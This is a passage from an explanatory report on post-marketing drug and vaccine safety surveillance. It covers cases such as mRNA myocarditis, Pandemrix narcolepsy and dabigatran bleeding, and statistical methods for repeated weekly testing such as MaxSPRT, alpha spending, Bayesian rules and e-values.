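One vaccinated man in the company's earlier trial of about 44,000 people had developed the same kind of clot with low platelets. The company briefly stopped the trial in October 2020, but investigators could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to recognize. Israel began using Pfizer's mRNA vaccine in December 2020 and vaccinated its population faster than any other country. On February 28, 2021, Israeli health officials told CDC they were seeing a large number of cases in young people soon after vaccination. In April, the US Department of Defense was looking into cases among military personnel. As late as April 27, CDC's director said the agency had deliberately looked for a signal in more than 200 million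 doses and had not seen one.

Health authorities recognized the link within two months. In mid-May, a CDC working group advised telling doctors about the reports. On June 1, an Israeli panel that had reviewed 275 cases concluded that a link with the second dose in young men was probable. The CDC's working group called an association likely on June 23, and the FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines on June 25, almost four months after the message from Israel.

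The delay was partly because the harm was concentrated in a small group. By June 11, VAERS had 1,226 reports of myocarditis or the related condition pericarditis after about 296 million doses, or roughly 4 per million. But among males aged 12 to 29, the reporting rate for myocarditis was about 41 per million second doses. Anyone who compared only the total number of reports with the background rate for the whole population could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

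Averaging across a whole population can hide much of the increase in risk for one group. Suppose young men normally account for a tenth of myocarditis cases, and the second dose raises their rate tenfold while leaving everyone else's unchanged. The relative risk after a second dose, across all ages and both sexes, is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If the analyst also includes an equal number of harmless first doses, the relative risk falls to 1.45.

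Cardiologists saw healthy young men arrive with chest pain a few days after a second dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Myocarditis is unusual enough in such patients that several cases in one hospital attracted attention. Military doctors were especially well placed to notice this because so many of their patients were young men. The Vaccine Safety Datalink's main weekly comparison, however, combined all ages, and most young people in the United States became eligible for vaccination months after the elderly.

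Once doctors had raised the question, the active systems helped answer it. According to Norén and colleagues, preplanned analyses in the VSD and in BEST, an FDA system for monitoring vaccines and other biological products, supported the suspicion and quickly measured the size of the risk. Larger studies from several countries then confirmed the risk and led to changes in vaccination programs.

### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

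Pandemrix was GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine against the 2009 swine flu. More than 30 million people in Europe received it, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2009. During 2010, sleep specialists in Helsinki noticed an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder in which people fall asleep suddenly during the day. Many of the children also had cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. In Sweden, health professionals reported six cases of narcolepsy in adolescents to the medicines regulator, which announced an investigation on August 18, 2010. Finland suspended the vaccine six days later, and the European Medicines Agency opened a review the same month. In July 2011 the agency advised against using Pandemrix in people under 20 unless no other suitable flu vaccine was available.

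Finnish researchers found 9.0 cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 person-years among people aged 4 to 19 vaccinated with Pandemrix and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, a relative risk of 12.7 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). They ended their main analysis on August 15, 2010, just before the news coverage began, because vaccinated children might have been diagnosed sooner than unvaccinated ones once their parents had read about the link. There was about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated. A trial would have needed about 48,000 vaccinated children to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

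Several things kept active surveillance from finding the problem first. Narcolepsy was not on the usual lists of outcomes to monitor after a flu vaccine, so few systems tested for it. Doctors confirm the diagnosis in a sleep laboratory, often months or years after the first symptoms, so a weekly search of diagnoses would have found little until then. The VSD could not have helped because Pandemrix was never used in the United States. By contrast, a few specialists examined a large proportion of the children who fell ill in Finland, and the onset was more sudden and severe than the specialists were used to.

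But the clinicians noticed the problem too late to protect most of the people affected. The vaccination campaigns had ended months before Sweden's announcement, so the discovery mainly protected people who might have received the vaccine in a later season. It is also unclear exactly how the vaccine contributed. Narcolepsy increased in Beijing after the same pandemic, although few of the patients there had been vaccinated, which suggests that the virus itself may trigger the disease in some people.

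### Dabigatran

Dabigatran drew many reports of bleeding, a harm everyone expected, and it was unclear what they meant. The FDA approved the drug in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. *Dabigatran, bleeding, and the regulators* (Moore, Cohen and Mattison, 2014) describes it as the first of a new group of drugs to compete with warfarin, which doctors had used for five decades. Both drugs prevent clots and therefore cause bleeding. In 2011 the FDA received more safety reports about dabigatran than about any other drug, according to NEJM's blog, and in December it issued a warning about the bleeding.

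In roughly dabigatran's first year on the market, it was the main suspect in 9,029 reports, and warfarin in 2,038. Bleeding accounted for 2,347 (26%) of dabigatran's reports and 647 (32%) of warfarin's. Far more people took warfarin, so dabigatran had many more bleeding reports per user. But doctors were reporting more of everything about the new drug, and a PRR that used warfarin as the comparator would have been about 0.8, which gives no sign of excess bleeding. Of the reported bleeds, 15% were fatal for dabigatran and 7% for warfarin, but doctors may have been less inclined to report a minor bleed on a new drug, or a fatal one on an old drug.

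The FDA estimated actual bleeding rates with Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of Sentinel, by comparing new users of dabigatran and warfarin through December 2011. Bleeding in the stomach or intestines occurred 1.6 times per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 times with warfarin. For bleeding in the brain, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013), the FDA's Southworth, Reichman and Unger concluded that the reports had given a distorted picture and called the case "a salient example of stimulated reporting."

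Critics pointed out that Mini-Sentinel's result for bleeding in the stomach and intestines contradicted better evidence. Dabigatran increased such bleeding by 41% in the combined randomized trials, according to the NHS's summary of *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel Program*. Those trials assigned drugs at random, so the two groups of patients were alike. In Mini-Sentinel, doctors had chosen who received the new drug, and the FDA had not adjusted the comparison for differences in age or health.

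A difference in patients' ages alone could reverse the result. Suppose that on warfarin, patients under 75 bleed at a rate of 2 and older patients at a rate of 6, and that half of warfarin users are 75 or older. Their average rate is 4. Now suppose dabigatran raises the rate by 30% in both groups, to 2.6 and 7.8, but only a tenth of its users are 75 or older. Their average rate is 3.1, so dabigatran appears to reduce bleeding by more than a fifth even though it increases bleeding in both age groups.

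Two studies of patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, then adjusted for such differences. In one, described in I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014), 9% of dabigatran users and 5.9% of warfarin users had a major bleed. Its researchers criticized the FDA for relying on an unadjusted comparison. The FDA's own study, *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran or Warfarin* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015), matched more than 130,000 new users of the two drugs on their recorded characteristics. Dabigatran was again associated with more bleeding in the stomach and intestines, but with less bleeding in the brain, fewer strokes and fewer deaths.

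| Evidence | Stomach and intestinal bleeding, dabigatran relative to warfarin | Brain bleeding, dabigatran relative to warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials, combined (NHS summary) | 1.41 | Not compared |
| Mini-Sentinel, unadjusted (Southworth and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Medicare, adjusted (I.M. Matters) | 1.85 | 0.32 |
| Medicare, matched (Graham and colleagues) | 1.28 | 0.34 |

The FDA suggested that its two results might differ because Medicare patients are older, according to the Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show*. Age may explain part of the difference, since the extra bleeding in the Medicare study was concentrated among the oldest patients. But the trials also included younger people, and their results match the Medicare study's. The unadjusted comparison therefore looks like the least reliable of the four for this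 kind of bleeding. The FDA was right that the volume of reports was little guide to how the drugs compared, but its first attempt to correct the impression they gave overcorrected.

### A flood of weak papers

Anyone can download FAERS and calculate a PRR in an afternoon. According to Retraction Watch, the number of studies mining FAERS for signals rose from around 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) found that the annual number of papers on FAERS rose 5.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.4-fold for genomics, their control topic. Titles also became more alike, with 20% containing the word "safety" in 2025, up from 7%. The researchers suspect that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, are using AI to fill in templates, though a publication count cannot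 show which papers came from a paper mill.

Khouri complains that many of the papers have no research question. One reported pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as an adverse event of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. An evaluator at a regulator would have dismissed this within minutes. But publishing such a finding in a journal can lead patients to stop taking a drug they need, or lead other researchers to spend money testing the finding. Retractions are unlikely to help much, because the calculations are usually genuine.

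Some journals have therefore restricted these studies. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, where they made up nearly 60% of all papers in 2024, stopped considering unsolicited ones in July 2025. The publisher Frontiers now requires independent validation in another data source, and its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 submissions based on FAERS since July 2024.

A complete ban would also block useful analyses. Khouri himself cites a disproportionality analysis that linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer. Further studies corroborated the finding, which led to a change in the drug's label. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) notes that for some rare reactions, reports may be the main or only evidence available.

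More than 75% of published disproportionality analyses left out details that readers need to understand or repeat them, and more than two thirds overinterpreted or misinterpreted their results, according to *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents the field's response, a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. A panel of 34 experts began with 97 suggestions and voted in several rounds, requiring at least 80% agreement. They ended with 32 recommendations for the body of a paper and 12 for the abstract.

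Under the guideline, authors should explain why they did the analysis and why reports can answer the question. They should give the dates of the data, the threshold for a signal and every exclusion, separate reactions that doctors already expect from new ones, and describe any review of individual cases. They also have to state that disproportionality alone cannot prove cause or measure incidence. A paper could meet all these requirements and still examine a pointless drug-event pair, and Fusaroli and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge whether a signal is real. The guideline does make errors like the sildenafil one harder to make, because authors have to describe the drug's use before they report a possible reaction to it.

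## How can data be tested every week without repeated looks causing false alarms?

The Vaccine Safety Datalink receives new vaccination and diagnosis records every week, so in two years its researchers can compare observed and expected cases about a hundred times. An ordinary statistical test is designed for only one comparison, and each further one raises the probability of a false alarm. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson calculated how quickly this risk grows, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Applying an ordinary 5% test ten times to accumulating trial data gives a nearly 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

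If the ten tests used separate data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The actual probability is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so one week's result is usually close to the previous week's. But the probability keeps rising with the number of looks and approaches 100% if they never stop. McPherson also found that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks would bring the overall probability back to 5%. Vaccine researchers needed a similar correction for data that arrive every week, often for an unpredictable number of weeks. They turned to sequential tests, which analysts can apply repeatedly while controlling the total false-alarm probability.

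### Wald's test and a contradiction

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and manufacturers used it to monitor industrial processes. For a vaccine, the analyst first chooses a specific relative risk *r* to test against a relative risk of 1, meaning no harm. At each look, the analyst calculates how probable the observed number of cases would be under each possibility and divides one probability by the other. If the background rate predicts μ cases and *c* have occurred, and rare events follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events), the logarithm of that ratio is

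log ratio = *c* ln *r* − (*r* − 1)μ

Each observed case adds ln *r* to the total, and each expected case subtracts *r* − 1. The analyst stops if the total reaches an upper limit, which signals harm, or falls to a lower one, in which case the analyst accepts that there is no harm. For a false-alarm probability of 5% and a power of 90%, Wald's limits are about 2.9 and −2.3. These limits hold approximately however often the analyst looks at the data.

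Whether the test indicates harm or safety can depend entirely on *r*. Suppose the background rate predicts 500 cases and 600 occur. With *r* set to 1.2, the log ratio is 600 × 0.182 − 100, or about +9, strong evidence of harm. With *r* set to 2, the log ratio is 600 × 0.693 − 500, or about −84, overwhelming evidence of no harm. Both results are correct, because the data fit a relative risk of 1.2 better than 1, and fit 1 far better than 2. Any ratio of observed to expected cases between about 1.10 and 1.44 counts as evidence of harm when *r* is 1.2 and as evidence of safety when *r* is 2.

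The VSD team ran into this problem. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (2007), Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues credit their late colleague Margarette Kolczak with proposing sequential methods for the network, and CDC researchers tried out Wald's test in 2002 and 2003. According to Davis, the team later began monitoring a new combination vaccine for children at one health plan. They had little evidence about what risk to expect, so they tested for both a 20% increase and a doubling. The test for a 20% increase signaled harm, while the test for a doubling indicated no increase. Davis first attributes the signal to the test for a doubling, which the formula makes impossible, but he explains the results correctly a paragraph later.

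A poor choice of *r* can also delay a signal when the harm is large. If an analyst tests for a relative risk of 1.2, each case adds only 0.18 to the log ratio. Even if the expected number of cases is close to zero, a signal would take 16 cases, compared with two if the analyst had chosen 10.

### The maximized test

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the team, solved the problem by estimating the relative risk from the data. His maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, compares a relative risk of 1 with whichever value above 1 fits the data best. To find that value, the analyst differentiates Wald's log ratio with respect to *r*, which gives *c*/*r* − μ, and sets the result to zero. The best fit is *r* = *c*/μ, the observed number divided by the expected number. Putting it back into the formula gives the log likelihood ratio (LLR):

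LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* ln(*c*/μ)

This applies when *c* is larger than μ. Otherwise, the LLR is zero, because the test looks only for increases in risk. For 600 cases when 500 were expected, the best-fitting relative risk is 1.2 and the LLR is about 9.4. Because the test uses the best-fitting value, there are no longer versions with different preset risks that could give conflicting results.

This flexibility requires a higher threshold, because an analyst who picks the best-fitting relative risk after seeing the data makes the evidence for harm appear as strong as possible at every look. The analyst also decides in advance to end surveillance when μ, the number of cases predicted from the background rate, reaches a limit called *T*. If the LLR reaches the critical value before then, there is a signal. Otherwise, surveillance ends without one.

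Kulldorff and Silva give exact critical values that hold the probability of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period. With *T* = 20, the critical value is 3.628. Suppose 6 cases have occurred when the background rate predicted 2. The LLR is (2 − 6) + 6 ln 3 = 2.59, which is too low to signal. A seventh case would raise it to 3.77 and produce a signal. An ordinary one-sided 5% test would need an LLR of only about 1.35, so it would have signaled at 5 cases.

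### Power, speed and a minimum number of cases

With *T* = 20, MaxSPRT has 92% power if the vaccine doubles the risk, and it detects a tripling almost every time. But if the relative risk is 1.5, its power is only 45%. A single test at the end of the same period would have about 60% power, because it would need 29 cases for a signal and MaxSPRT needs 34. Repeated testing can find a problem sooner, though. When the risk doubles and MaxSPRT signals, it does so on average when the background rate would have predicted 6.96 cases, about a third of the way through the period.

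At the New York rate of intussusception, one case would be expected for about every 102,000 doses with one week of follow-up. Surveillance with *T* = 20 would therefore cover about 2 million doses. On average, a signal would come after about 710,000 doses for a doubled risk, 270,000 for a tripled risk, and 29,000 for a tenfold risk.

Researchers can increase power by continuing surveillance for longer. If *T* rises from 20 to 50, power to detect a relative risk of 1.5 rises from 45% to 80%, while the critical value increases only from 3.63 to 3.82. Kulldorff and Silva point out that a few extra months or years cost little once the system is running, whereas a clinical trial has to recruit and pay for every extra patient. But the extra data arrive slowly. At *T* = 50, a signal for a relative risk of 1.5 takes an average of 20 expected cases, or about 2 million doses in the intussusception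 example.

The original MaxSPRT can signal after a single case if that case comes early enough. With *T* = 20, the case must occur before the expected number of cases reaches about 0.01, which for intussusception would be within the first thousand doses. One case is very weak evidence, but a harmless vaccine has about a 1% chance of producing one that early, which accounts for a fifth of the 5% allowance for false alarms. Signals from only one or two cases account for about a third of the allowance.

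VSD researchers sometimes required at least two or three cases before acting, but they left the critical value unchanged, which made the test stricter than they intended. Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the critical value for different minimum numbers of cases. With *T* = 20, it falls from 3.628 to 3.288 for a minimum of three cases and to 2.998 for a minimum of six. Requiring a minimum therefore removes the least reliable signals and reduces the evidence needed for later ones.

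| Expected cases so far | Cases needed, no minimum | Cases needed, minimum of three | Cases needed, minimum of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 | 34 | 33 | 32 |

These small changes improve both power and speed. When the risk is doubled, requiring at least six events before a signal raises the power from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 expected cases to 6.57. A minimum of ten raises the power a little further, but the average time returns to 6.96. The best minimum depends on the true relative risk, which nobody knows in advance. In a design with 95% power to detect a relative risk of 1.5, a minimum of ten gives the fastest signals if the true relative risk is 1.5, six if it is 2, and two if it is 4. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six, because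 larger risks are the most important to find quickly. Monitoring still has to begin with the first doses, because the first few people vaccinated could all become ill.

### Where the expected number comes from

All these calculations treat the expected number of cases as known. In practice, researchers choose one of three comparators to supply it.

A **historical comparator** is a group of people from before the vaccine came into use. Researchers multiply that group's rate of illness, usually adjusted for age and sex, by the number of people who have now received the vaccine to get an expected number of cases, then apply the Poisson version of MaxSPRT. Large historical datasets make this the fastest comparison for rare events. When Lieu and colleagues monitored a new meningococcal vaccine, they expected only 0.083 cases of low platelet count by week 12, based on the historical rate. One case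 occurred, which gave an LLR of 1.58. A second would have raised it to 4.45, above the critical value of 2.86.

The risk is that the background rate has changed for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. Before adopting MaxSPRT, the VSD team tested its system on old records of whooping cough vaccines. Trials had shown that the newer, acellular vaccines caused fewer seizures than the whole-cell vaccines they replaced, but the records seemed to show the opposite. Davis explains that the health plans had probably become better at recording diagnoses, so seizure rates appeared to rise just as the safer vaccines arrived. The team got the correct result only after adjusting for this trend. Influenza vaccines are similarly difficult to monitor because both vaccination and many of the illnesses of interest vary from season to season.

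A **concurrent comparator** is a group of similar people who did not receive the vaccine during the same period. Changes in recording or in seasonal illness should affect both groups alike. In the meningococcal study, researchers matched each vaccination to one comparison period, the 42 days after a preventive visit at which a child did not receive the vaccine.

Here they used the binomial version of MaxSPRT, which considers how the cases divide between the two groups. Let *z* be the ratio of comparison time to exposed time. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a probability *p* = 1/(1 + *z*) of occurring in the exposed group. With *c* of *n* cases in that group, the test statistic is

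LLR = *c* ln[*c*/(*np*)] + (*n* − *c*) ln[(*n* − *c*)/(*n*(1 − *p*))]

This applies when the exposed group has more than its expected share of the cases, and a term with no cases counts as zero. With equal groups, *p* is one half. In the analysis of facial paralysis, the first two cases were in the vaccinated group, for an LLR of 2 ln 2, or 1.39. The third case was also a vaccinated child, which raised the LLR to 2.08. The next case was in the comparison group, and the LLR dropped to 0.52. By week 44 each group had four cases and the LLR was zero. The critical value was 2.89, so the earliest possible signal would have required five cases, all in the vaccinated group, for an LLR of 3.47.

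Good comparison groups can be hard to find. Strict matching on age, sex, health plan and week would have left about half of the vaccinated periods without a match, so Lieu and colleagues loosened the matching criteria. The problem is worse when nearly everyone in an age group receives a vaccine, as with routine infant vaccines, because few children remain for comparison. People who decline a vaccine may also differ from those who accept it. By week 106 of the study, the vaccinated group had had 12 seizures and the comparison group had had 20. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups may also have differed in health.

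A **self-controlled comparator** uses a different period in the same person's life. Researchers might count cases in the 28 days after vaccination, called the risk window, and in the following 56 days, called the control window. Here *z* is 2, so each case has a one-third probability of falling in the risk window if the vaccine is harmless. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of anything that stays constant for each person, such as sex or a chronic illness. But researchers must wait for the control window to end, and the background rate may change between the two windows. For RotaShield, control windows after a first dose would have fallen at ages when intussusception is naturally more common, which would have hidden some of the harm.

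The VSD calls its near-real-time monitoring rapid cycle analysis, and other networks have adopted the approach. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 such studies and found that 61% used some form of MaxSPRT. Just over half tested the data weekly and 28% monthly. Most used a historical comparator, particularly in a pandemic, when researchers want an answer before enough comparison data have accumulated. Some studies use several comparators, and a signal that appears with only one can point to a problem in the data. A sequential test controls false alarms caused by chance but not those caused by a biased comparator.

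### Alpha spending

Kulldorff's original critical values for MaxSPRT assume that an analyst checks the data after every case. When cases arrive in large batches, the analyst checks less often and has fewer chances of a false alarm, so these values are stricter than necessary. *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Li, Stewart and Rose, 2020) simulated surveillance with ten looks, one after every 50,000 doses. For a seizure rate typical of young children, MaxSPRT's false-alarm rate was 0.8% instead of the intended 5%, and the test missed a relative risk of 1.2 in 62% of the simulations.

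Workshop slides from the Sentinel Initiative (2018) call this unused allowance "alpha wasting." The remedy is alpha spending, in which the analyst sets a schedule before surveillance begins for how much of the total false-alarm probability, alpha, the tests may use by each point in time. The analyst then chooses each test's threshold to stay within the schedule, and the next test can use any alpha left over.

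*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with two looks at self-controlled data, in which each case has a one-third probability of falling in the risk window if the vaccine is harmless. The plan allows a cumulative false-alarm probability of 2.5% by the first look and 5% by the second. At the first look there are four cases, and a signal requires all four to be in the risk window. The probability of a false alarm is then (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, which leaves about 1.3 percentage points unused. Three more cases arrive before the second look, and the threshold becomes five out of seven, for a total false-alarm probability of 4.9%. If the analyst had discarded the unused 1.3 points, the threshold would have been six.

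Spending more alpha early can detect a large harm sooner, while saving alpha for later gives more power to detect a small one. Kulldorff and Silva's minimum number of cases is a simple way to save alpha. For a fixed amount of data, more frequent looks reduce power somewhat, but researchers can restore it by extending surveillance. *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2015) therefore concludes that a surveillance system should try to obtain data as frequently as possible.

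Planning can still be awkward. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) explains that the critical value depends on the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each one, and that researchers may not know how quickly people will take up a new vaccine. Li and colleagues add that the choice of *T* is often partly arbitrary. In one influenza study, the researchers set it 20% above the highest number of cases in previous years. What to do after a signal is also unclear. In theory the tests should stop because they have used up their alpha, but safety researchers usually want to keep watching.

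### Uncertain rates and revised records

The Poisson version of MaxSPRT treats the historical rate as exact, but a rate estimated from a small group could easily be wrong. Suppose researchers find 10 cases in their historical data when the true rate would produce 15 on average. The chance of finding 10 or fewer is about 12%. A harmless vaccine will then seem to have a relative risk of 1.5. With *T* = 20, the test will signal about 45% of the time, as often as it would for a real risk of that size.

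The conditional MaxSPRT allows for this uncertainty by treating the historical and current cases as two samples, both subject to chance. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives exact critical values for it. Silva and Maro recommend the conditional version when the historical group is less than five times the size of the group under surveillance.

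The current data can also be wrong, because hospitals and insurers create these records for care and billing and may later correct a diagnosis or a date. Lieu and colleagues found that some claims took several months to arrive. Yet most sequential tests assume that data from earlier looks never change. In Silva and Maro's two-look example, four cases in the risk window were enough for a signal at the first look. If one of those cases turns out to belong in the control window, only three of the four were in the risk window. A threshold of three would have had a false-alarm probability of 11%, more than twice the allowance for the whole study.

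Researchers have usually handled errors found in data they have already tested by keeping the data as they stood at each look, or by restarting the alpha schedule as though they had spent nothing. Silva and Maro's alternative, robust alpha spending, builds in a margin of error. Researchers specify the largest net number of cases that might be in the wrong group, and the method raises the thresholds accordingly. In Silva and Maro's simulations with equal exposed and comparison groups, three such errors raised the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test to 18%. With a margin of three, the rate was 4%.

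The researchers also applied the method to real data from nine sites, extracted soon after the events and again several months later. The first extraction had 16 cases among treated patients and 4 in the comparison group. The threshold was 16, so the ordinary test signaled. In the second extraction, one comparison case had disappeared. With a margin of one, the threshold would have been 17, and the researchers would have had to wait for more data. The product was already known to cause the harm, so here the margin would have delayed a correct signal.

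The margin can delay a signal considerably. When the risk doubled and the records contained no errors, the ordinary binomial test needed an average of 53 cases, counting both groups, to signal. With an unnecessary margin of three, it needed 78. The delay was much smaller in the Poisson version, where adding one to the margin added about two cases. Silva and Maro suggest choosing the margin by extracting the same test dataset after every update and counting how much it changes, which takes little effort when the updates are weekly.

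### The Bayesian alternative

Researchers using Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each relative risk seems before any data arrive, and update it at every look. Each update gives a range of plausible relative risks, and a common rule is to signal when the 95% interval lies entirely above 1.

Li and colleagues chose a gamma distribution with its peak at a relative risk of 1. When *c* cases have occurred and μ were expected, the average estimate of the relative risk is (*c* + 2.6) ÷ (μ + 1.6). The FDA's gamma-Poisson method applies the same kind of shrinkage to voluntary reports. They compared their rule with MaxSPRT on VSD records of seizures with fever in young children who received a flu vaccine in 2010–2011.

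| Week | Doses so far | Cases observed | Cases expected | LLR (signal at 3.47) | Bayesian 95% interval for the relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35,663 | 3 | 1.65 | 0.44 | 0.46 to 3.10 |
| 11 | 54,904 | 7 | 2.54 | 2.63 | 1.04 to 3.83 |
| 12 | 72,542 | 9 | 3.37 | 3.22 | 1.15 to 3.73 |
| 13 | 88,592 | 15 | 4.10 | 8.54 | 1.79 to 4.58 |

The Bayesian rule signaled in week 11, two weeks and about 34,000 doses before MaxSPRT. At that point the observed number was 2.75 times the expected number, and the prior pulled the estimated ratio down to 2.3. The interval also shows how large the harm might be, which MaxSPRT does not do directly, and researchers can keep updating it after a signal.

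The Bayesian rule was faster partly because it accepted more false alarms. In the simulations where MaxSPRT had a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and missed 62% of harms with a relative risk of 1.2, the Bayesian rule had a false-alarm rate of 6% to 10% and missed 26% to 30%. A stricter Bayesian rule with a 97.5% interval had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 39%. Li and colleagues argue that missing a real harm is as serious as raising a false alarm, particularly when the harm is rare and severe. That is a reasonable case for accepting more false alarms, but it applies to any method. The comparison probably exaggerates the Bayesian advantage, because a MaxSPRT with thresholds calculated for ten looks would have reached the permitted 5% false-alarm rate and missed fewer harms.

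Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*, extended the approach to handle biased data as well as chance. They estimated the bias from negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccine is believed not to cause, and used it to correct the main estimate. Their method also does not need a fixed schedule of looks.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

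A newer group of methods uses e-values to control the total false-alarm probability without a fixed schedule or a limit like *T*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which applies them to survey experiments, defines an e-value as a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true (here, that the vaccine does not increase the risk). An e-process is a running series of such measures that keeps this property whenever the researcher decides to stop, even if the decision depends on the data.

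An e-process is like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with $1 and, with each new piece of data, bets that the vaccine is harmful. If it is harmless, no strategy for betting or stopping can raise the gambler's average holdings above $1. A gambler who plans to stop at $20 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, since a higher chance would push the average above $1. Ville's inequality is the general result that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, however many times the researcher looks.

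Wald's ratio is an e-process if the researcher fixes the relative risk, *r*, in advance, but MaxSPRT's ratio isn't, because it uses whichever relative risk best fits the data already collected. This is why MaxSPRT needs a limit on surveillance, and why its critical value rises from 3.63 at *T* = 20 to 4.32 at *T* = 1,000.

Researchers can avoid Wald's contradiction by averaging the ratios for several relative risks, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process. Suppose they give equal weight to relative risks of 1.2 and 2. With 600 cases against 500 expected, the ratio is about 12,000 for 1.2 and practically zero for 2, so the average is about 6,000, above the threshold of 20. With 7 cases against 2 expected, the average is only about 10. MaxSPRT with *T* = 20 would signal, but this e-process would need 9 cases. Other weights would give different results, and including larger relative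 risks would help detect severe harms sooner.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) shows the same loss of power in data from a trial published in 1965. With 100 patients in each group, 7% had died on one treatment and 1% on another. The patients' original order was not available, so the researchers simulated one. Because there were so few deaths, the e-value peaked at 15.3, short of the 40 needed for a signal at their chosen 2.5% level.

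## What happened when the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested new vaccines every week?

Over three years of weekly testing, the Vaccine Safety Datalink produced ten signals about new vaccines, and only one reflected a real harm. Chance would probably have produced just one or two false alarms, so most of the other nine had causes other than chance. The network has since spent months explaining a signal about strokes. The network was also too small to measure a rare nerve disorder that followed a shingles vaccine.

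### The weekly routine

Each health care organization in the VSD keeps its members' records behind its own firewall. A coordinating center sends every site the same program, which counts how many people were vaccinated that week and how many vaccinated people had particular diagnoses, by age and sex. According to Davis, each weekly file has only 5 to 10 variables. Researchers who see a possible problem usually want more detail, such as ethnicity or other illnesses, but Davis argues that adding it would make monitoring slower and more expensive, so the team kept the files small. Even so, turning hospital and billing records into usable data often took several full-time programmers.

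Researchers choose the outcomes before monitoring begins, using trial results, VAERS reports and published studies. Each outcome has its own test, so a short list limits false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability and the outcomes are independent, a harmless vaccine will cause at least one false alarm 30% of the time with seven outcomes and 69% with 23. But the tests won't detect a harm that isn't on the list.

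The files arrive weekly, but the data may be incomplete. If vaccinations appear in the records immediately but only 70% of the diagnoses have arrived, a vaccine that raises the risk by 40% will look harmless when compared with the historical rate. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* explains that researchers often wait until at least 90% of the data are in, and have waited 12 weeks in some VSD studies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could not wait that long, so they used past reporting lags to estimate how many diagnoses were still missing.

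In the trial run on old records, the system easily detected the known link between RotaShield and intussusception, but changes in how seizures were recorded at first reversed the ranking of two whooping cough vaccines.

### Ten signals, one real harm

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the VSD monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each in a population of 9.2 million. With a 5% false-alarm probability for each of the 25 to 35 pairs of vaccine and outcome, chance would produce one or two false signals on average, but the VSD had nine.

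Yih and colleagues traced the false signals to several causes:

- imprecise estimates of the background rate
- changes over time in how often an illness occurred or how doctors coded it
- unsuitable comparison groups
- other differences between the vaccinated people and the comparison group
- wrong diagnosis codes in the medical records
- chance

A sequential test protects only against the last of these. The team corrected some of the preventable causes, but Yih and colleagues expect others to affect any active surveillance system. According to Davis, the researchers dismissed most of the nine fairly quickly. They reported only the real signal to people outside the network, so the false ones took up staff time but did not alarm the public.

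One real harm among ten signals is a positive predictive value of 10%. With only ten signals, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%.

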